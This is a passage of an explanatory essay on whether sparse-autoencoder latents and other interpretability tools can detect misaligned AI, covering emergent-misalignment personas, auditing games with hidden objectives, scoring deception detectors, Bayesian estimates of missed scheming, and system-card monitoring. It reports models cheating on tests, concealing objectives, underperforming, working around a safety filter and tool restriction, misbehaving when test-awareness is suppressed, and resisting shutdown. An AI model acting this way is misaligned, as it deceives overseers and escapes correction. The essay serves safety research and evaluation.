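The latent may also give an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until at least a quarter was bad. The latent's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but did worse on separate tests of deception. These results are promising, but Wang and colleagues chose this latent because it rose in models they knew were misaligned, so the results don't show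 how often it would miss an unfamiliar problem or raise a false alarm. They also call their case relatively straightforward, because the behaviour was known and easy to reproduce, and the harmful training was brief.

Later work supports the persona explanation in other models. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported similar latents in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Harmful training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in normal models. The researchers then used the latents to search a million web documents from a pretraining collection, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Reading a million documents without such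 a guide would be impractical, although an ordinary text search could find stories about villains once someone thought to look for them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions from a model that nobody has yet misaligned. This is better evidence that the personas exist before misalignment than finding them in a model that already misbehaves. The paper also cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that separately trained models converge on nearly the same plain direction. So the persona doesn't seem to be an artefact of one SAE, but finding it doesn't require an SAE either.

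### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a problem that someone else has deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

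That shows SAEs can help people find an objective they didn't know about, but not that SAEs were necessary. Teams that can trace a behaviour to training data could also find it by reading or searching that data. The game introduced a way to question the model without looking inside it, by making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret as an assistant doesn't necessarily stop it from revealing the secret when it writes as the user.

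Human investigators can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. To compare tools systematically, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The investigator had up to ten guesses, and they ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

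With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. This tool had another language model write varied text openings, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

In one case SAEs did help. A model had a hidden scepticism towards laws that regulate AI, and the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With an SAE, the investigator saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy as a result, and succeeded in 8 runs. But two ways of questioning the model with automatically written prompts each succeeded in 15 runs, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop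 their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how much the SAE helps.

A relevant label isn't always enough for an investigator to find the behaviour. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A person or a more capable model might have linked those latents to the cheating.

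Questioning doesn't always work either. On the models that best resisted confessing, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, in which questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. They mention another alternative to SAEs, from Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and could infer the subject of the training data much more accurately than by prompting. That comparison needs the model from before fine-tuning, but no labelled dictionary.

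### Scoring a detector without known cases

All these investigators could check their answers, because someone had planted the behaviour or observed it beforehand. With strategic deception, there may be no known answer to check against. Smith and colleagues define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and misleading reflexes. A poker player who bluffs because of what the other players will think meets the definition, but an opossum that fools predators by reflexively playing dead does not.

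It is hard to tell which of these a model resembles. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the experiment's monitor didn't catch. The model might have planned to hide its reasons, or training might have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries of applicants of some nationalities. The text looks the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell whether to label it as strategic deception.

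A model's false statement may not conflict with what it represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The researchers think the instructions may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim wasn't a lie. By contrast, Gemini dropped its MASK roles almost immediately when told to stop role-playing, so two prompts that look alike may need different labels.

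An SAE can find a latent that influences dishonest behaviour without labelled examples or a trained probe. In the version of GPT-4o trained to cheat, Wang and colleagues found a latent that is highly active on conversations in which one character deceives another. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to know. But the latent's label comes from text about deception, and testing whether it is also active when the model itself is deceiving someone requires confirmed cases of the model doing so.

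Suppose a test set has 100 answers marked "deceptive", of which 80 are role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A perfect detector of role-play would flag 80 of them, and a perfect detector of strategic deception only 20. The test would favour the wrong detector, whether it was a probe or a labelled latent. If the set had no strategic deception, the strategic deception detector would score zero, and its sensitivity to strategic deception would be undefined (0 divided by 0).

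Researchers could instead study knowingly false statements, which are easier to produce. But they would still have to establish what the model believed and decide whether a line spoken by a fictional character counts as false. Training a model to deceive doesn't avoid these difficulties, because it may learn only to give a wrong answer after a certain cue. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour depends on what the model thinks the other person believes. This can help to distinguish strategic deception from a learned response to a cue. But the test requires knowing the model's beliefs, and a model that is keeping up a lie can't be trusted to report them.

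The clearest labels for deception come from chains of thought in which a model states that it intends to deceive. In 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that the most sophisticated cases they knew of still relied on such written reasoning. But if researchers label only these cases as deceptive, a probe may learn to detect talk of deception, and a latent labelled "deception" may score well by detecting the same talk. Any deception the model planned without writing it down would be labelled honest, so a detector that caught it would be marked wrong.

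## How far does this lower the risk of missing a dangerous behaviour?

Without confirmed cases of strategic deception, nobody can measure how often a detector misses it. Developers still have to decide whether to release their models, so they need to know how much a search through labelled components should change their estimate of the danger. Four people debated this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were sceptical, while Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful. Oliver Habryka took part and moderated. The four were mainly worried about scheming, in which a model behaves well under supervision so that it can pursue other goals later.

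### What a deception latent adds to a probe

Habryka suggested asking a model an innocuous question that might bear on an escape attempt, then checking whether components for murder and deception become active. He accepted that this would miss most deception but thought it could give a useful warning. Greenblatt replied that a probe trained to detect murder and deception would work better and would not require assuming that the SAE had found the right components. Shlegeris thought simpler methods, such as questioning the model, were more promising than either.

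Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try. He would trust a deception latent somewhat more than a probe, but expected the latent to be harder to find, because deception probably splits into many subtler latents that blend into ordinary reasoning about other people. Later comparisons mostly support Greenblatt. For example, Google DeepMind found that sparse probes were worse than a linear probe at detecting unfamiliar harmful requests.

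Greenblatt did think that examining the connections between components and running interventions could improve on a probe. In one test he proposed, someone trains a model to write in a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code. A probe for sadness can detect the tone but not what triggers it. Nanda suggested that an investigator with a good SAE could look for surprising connections to the "sad tone" latent. If one came from a latent for programming errors, the investigator could add a bug to working code and see whether the tone changed. A change would confirm the trigger even if both labels were slightly wrong.

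The same approach could in principle find what triggers sabotage. Finding the trigger would be harder if it came long before the sabotage in the text, because attention would have to carry the signal, and attribution graphs often don't show why a head attended where it did.

### Why a small remainder can matter

The sceptics' main objection was about the part of a model that an explanation leaves out. Researchers often measure this by replacing the model, or a piece of it, with the explanation and comparing losses:

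share explained = (L_baseline − L_explanation) / (L_baseline − L_model)

The baseline is a crude method, such as predicting each token from its overall frequency. Shlegeris pointed out that an explanation can score very well on this scale without covering anything that makes the model clever. Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from things that weak models also do, such as getting basic grammar right, so GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement.

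Greenblatt estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98 per cent of GPT-4's improvement over a baseline would predict text no better than GPT-3.5 does. He said he still needed to check the figure, so it is only a rough guide. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the baseline had a loss of 7, GPT-4 a loss of 2.0 and GPT-3.5 a loss of 2.1, GPT-3.5 would achieve 4.9 / 5, or 98 per cent, of GPT-4's improvement. An explanation that covered 90 per cent might therefore describe only abilities that much weaker and safer models also have.

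Greenblatt preferred to convert the loss into the training compute needed to reach it, as the VPD researchers later did. When their four-layer model runs on only the subcomponents with importance above zero, it keeps about 97 per cent of the original's improvement over a uniform guess, but its loss is only as good as that of a model pretrained with 11.8 per cent of the compute.

Nanda found the argument compelling but did not accept that an explanation needs to cover 99 per cent of performance to be useful. He thought GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 mostly because it got a few crucial things right, not because it was 1 per cent better everywhere. Explaining one of those things could be valuable even if the rest of the model remained unexplained. He also suspected that some of the missing performance came from crude ablations, for instance when an ablation removes one of two components that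 normally cancel each other out. Shlegeris asked why anyone should blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could help separate the two causes.

Nanda's first point is a good reply for someone studying a known behaviour, who can check the explanation on that behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants reassurance about unknown ones. If the important differences between models lie in a few places, an average over ordinary text is an even poorer guide to whether an explanation includes them. To list all of a model's features and show that none is deceptive, Nanda thought researchers would need to explain something like 99.9 per cent. So the two sides disagreed about the value of partial explanations, but much less about what it would take to rule out deception.

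Shlegeris proposed a way to test whether an explanation captures what makes a model capable. Researchers would pick tasks on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, then check whether an explanation of the large model closes 80 per cent of the gap between their scores. Greenblatt gave a similar example in which GPT-3.5 solved about 20 per cent of a set of programming problems and GPT-4 solved about 50 per cent. He would have been impressed by an explanation that reached 40 per cent. Both expected such attempts to fail. The best explanation of a component that Nanda could offer at the time covered a single attention head in GPT-2 small. It recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect on the loss, or 30 to 40 per cent in a more specific version.

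### Finding a bad mechanism and ruling one out

One convincing example is enough to show that a model has a bad mechanism. Greenblatt thought that interpretability, if it succeeded, could provide extremely good examples by finding inputs that lead a model to try to take over. Anyone could check such an input by running the model on it. This evidence would be just as strong if the decomposition were incomplete and many of its labels were wrong. Other ways of studying a model's internals might also find such inputs, so components would still need to be compared with them.

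Ruling out a bad mechanism requires a claim about the whole model, because if most of the model is unexplained, scheming could be in that part. Greenblatt argued that even a complete explanation might not be enough. The explanation could be a huge program in which every variable is understandable and has roughly the expected effect, but interactions that nobody foresaw still add up to scheming. For example, a model might have one component for whether anyone is watching, another for whether a record can be deleted and a third for unfinished goals. All three have innocent uses, so a reviewer who read the labels one at a time would have no reason to object.

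Lucius Bushnaq, who later helped to develop stochastic parameter decomposition, described a related problem in a comment on the debate. He imagined a model whose first half turns a request for an animal picture into 50 numbers, for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and whose second half draws an animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though that half uses only the 50 properties. Someone could set the properties to suit a unicorn and get a drawing of one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. The SAE would have no "unicorn" latent, so a reviewer could not learn from its latents that this was possible. In the same way, an SAE trained on ordinary text might have no latent for a harmful behaviour that the model could put together from common parts.

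Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models differ from this example because they perform a huge number of tasks. An SAE doesn't have room for a thousand specific latents per task, so it may have to represent the reusable properties. This defence is reasonable for SAEs with limited dictionaries, but it weakens as dictionaries grow and features split.

Partial understanding could still rule some things out. John Wentworth commented that if a small set of variables almost completely determines some part of a model's behaviour, researchers can ignore everything else when they explain that part. Rohin Shah answered that research on circuits already looks for such sets, but can't explain 99 per cent of even a single behaviour with a small set. The VPD researchers later had the same difficulty, when even 150 subcomponents did not fully explain one prediction of "her".

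### How much reassurance does a clean result give?

Shlegeris doubted that there was a single threshold above which an explanation is good enough to show that a model is safe. He suggested asking how strongly the evidence favours safety when a given share of features has been explained. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is scheming. The labelled components cover 80 per cent of the places where scheming could show, and a search finds 90 per cent of the scheming that shows in those places. The search would then find a scheming model 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time and miss it 28 per cent of the time. If the search never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of scheming to

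(0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.028 / 0.928 ≈ 3.0%

The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a clean result is for a safe model than for a scheming one. Here it is 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6. The odds of scheming fall by that factor, from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 32 (as a ratio of scheming to not scheming), while the probability falls by a factor of 3.3. With coverage c and detection rate d, the general formula is

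likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − cd)

| Coverage | Detection within it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of scheming after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1.2 | 8.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| 80% | 100% | 5.0 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 10.3 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 50 | 0.2% |

To reach a ratio of 10, coverage multiplied by detection has to be at least 90 per cent, which takes about 95 per cent for each. With coverage of 80 per cent, the ratio can't exceed 5 however good the search is. Greenblatt thought interpretability was unlikely ever to give him evidence against scheming with a ratio above 10, even if the field did well. In this calculation, that means he expected the search to miss at least a tenth of scheming models.

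A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a clean one. If the search raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe models, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 0.72 / 0.01 = 72 and raises the probability of scheming from 10 to 89 per cent. Even with 20 per cent coverage, a hit would raise it to 67 per cent, whereas a clean result would barely move it from 10 per cent. A hit, unlike a clean result, also gives an investigator something specific to test further to rule out a false alarm.

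Coverage, the chance that scheming lies in the part of the model that the decomposition captures, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It may be lower than the share of variance or performance explained, because scheming may be concentrated in the parts that a decomposition handles worst. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent, and scheming would presumably be rare. If scheming were equally likely to lie inside or outside the captured part, coverage would be 50 per cent, however much of the model as a whole the decomposition explained.

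On the other hand, scheming might show in several places, and the search would need to find only one. If it showed in three places and the search had an independent 72 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss all three only about 2 per cent of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since whatever hides one sign could easily hide the others.

### Testing on models built to misbehave

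Researchers could estimate the detection rate by training models to misbehave (often called model organisms) and counting how many the search catches. Shlegeris saw a problem with this approach, whichever training methods are allowed. If the people building the models may use only simple methods, such as fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, the result may be much easier to detect than scheming that arose naturally. If they may use any method, they can train the model specifically to defeat the search, which might then fail even though it would have caught a natural case.

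The estimate can depend heavily on which behaviours are used to test the search. If a search finds 90 per cent of planted behaviours but would find only 50 per cent of natural ones, a clean result at 80 per cent coverage lowers the probability of scheming from 10 per cent to 6.3 per cent, rather than to the 3.0 per cent implied by the test on planted behaviours. Small tests also leave the success rate uncertain. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's auditing game found the hidden objective, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams also investigated the same model.

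Greenblatt thought it would be hard to test an audit for deception without a more principled account of how the audit works, one that researchers could test in parts. For example, they could measure how often a latent misses paraphrases of its concept, or check whether a search finds harmless planted triggers such as the sad tone. A bad result on any part would be a reason to distrust the audit, though good results on every part wouldn't prove that the whole audit works.

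### How developers have used components before release

Developers often release a new model with a system card, which reports what the model can do and how they tested its safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with a version from early in its late-stage training. Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most on tests of misbehaviour. This suggested that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial.

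To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers used 100 scenarios that give the model an apparent opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files during a maintenance window. Normally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, and in over 80 per cent it wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers then suppressed ten latents related to fiction, fakery or simulation, one at a time. They did the same with four plain directions, each computed by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another. For example, they subtracted the activations on a sentence calling the scenario real from those on a sentence calling it fictional.

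Suppressing any of these latents made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents never led to misbehaviour, so general damage to the model probably wasn't the cause. The highest rate was still below that of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11 per cent.

These results made the perfect score on the original test less reassuring, because some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model representing the scenarios as artificial. But some of the suppressed latents may represent more than artificiality. The one for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it might make the model worse at recognising wrongdoing. Researchers could also have found much of this without an SAE, since Anthropic's main example of a response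 that changed from good to bad came from one of the plain directions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes using latents to monitor training. The researchers listed worrying concepts, including deception and cheating on tasks, and found latents for them by comparing pairs of contrasting texts. During training, they regularly sampled records of the model's behaviour and flagged any in which one of these latents was more active than in 99 per cent of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged records into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

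In one flagged record, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work and eventually found them. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model got around a restriction on its tools. The researchers fixed some of the training problems they found this way, but never trained the model directly on the latents' values.

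The monitoring found things worth knowing, but Anthropic presents them as individual cases and doesn't estimate how many similar ones the monitoring missed. Most of the latents came from a list of concepts chosen in advance, so a set of probes might have done the same job.

The card also shows how easy it is to read too much into a label. A safety filter blocked an early version of the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed with the decision, then wrote the script so that a user could add the setting later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but a second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the model's circumvention of a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

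Steering experiments on other reckless actions also had mixed results. Strengthening latents related to breaking rules made these actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because it sometimes made the model more cautious. Suppressing these latents might therefore remove a safeguard.

Later, briefer mentions fit the same pattern. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" SAE latents, attribution graphs and descriptions of activations as practical tools. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that its occasional reckless actions break rules.

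Components seem to have been supporting evidence in Anthropic's decisions. It chose the level of safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on automated tests of dangerous capabilities. For Mythos Preview, it describes behavioural tests as the "primary" evidence in its alignment assessment and covers the analysis of the model's internals separately. It also warns that its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. Anthropic does more interpretability research than most developers, so its practice may not be typical.

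### Is it worth trying to decompose whole models?

Some researchers want decompositions complete enough to support strong claims about a whole model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The VPD researchers also hope to explain entire models, but so far they have fully decomposed only very small ones. If they succeeded, a clean result could become strong evidence, as in the bottom rows of the table.

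In 2023, Nanda thought better SAEs might clear up much of the apparent mess inside models, if superposition was causing it. Shlegeris thought this argument was coherent, but that the results at the time did not support it by themselves. Similarly, parameter decomposition's current results on small models are a reason to continue the research, but they don't show that the method will reach the coverage it would need on large ones.

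Nanda has since become less ambitious about interpretability. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, he said that neither interpretability nor any other method would provide certainty about whether a model is deceptive. He now expects it to be fairly useful alongside other methods, and he favours starting with the simplest. When his team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down, they read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about its instructions. Once they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, the resistance disappeared, and they didn't need to look at its activations.

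The earlier calculation shows why several imperfect methods might be enough. Suppose the component search misses 28 per cent of scheming models, questioning misses half of those, and monitoring the model's written reasoning misses half of the models still undetected. Together they would miss only 7 per cent, and a clean result from all three would lower the probability of scheming from 10 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. The likelihood ratio would be 14, which is more than Greenblatt expected from interpretability alone.

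This depends on the methods failing in different cases. If all three miss the same models, adding the second and third leaves the probability at 3 per cent. This is a real risk because a model that recognises tests could both behave well under questioning and keep its plans out of its written reasoning. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, no tool helped much with the models that best resisted confessing. A component search is therefore most valuable if it catches what the other methods miss, even if it catches fewer cases overall.

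The harshest critics think the whole programme is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and the essay argues that no explanation short enough for a person to understand could capture them. A short explanation would keep the general patterns but lose the unusual cases, where the risks often are. The essay also lists earlier methods that disappointed. In one case, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a particular task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

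The essay's strongest point is the one about unusual cases, because it gives a reason to expect low coverage where coverage matters most. That is a strong reason not to rely on a search that finds no problems. It is much less of a reason to avoid using components to find problems, since one confirmed problem is useful however much the search misses. The argument from size is weaker, because no one person has to understand the whole explanation if language models can search it and people can check the parts that matter.

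The AI Frontiers essay recommends working with broader patterns of activity instead, an approach called representation engineering, which its author has also used. These methods are often simpler and may well be better for controlling known behaviours. But like probes, they usually start from a concept someone has chosen, so they don't solve the problem of finding behaviours nobody has thought of.

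The essay's claim that interpretability has brought almost no returns also dates from May 2025, before OpenAI published its work on the toxic persona latent and Anthropic's system cards included these methods. The returns since then have been real but modest. Even in 2023, Greenblatt thought it reasonable to put some resources into the field, and was willing to support work that wasn't yet competitive, as long as researchers eventually compared it seriously with simpler methods.
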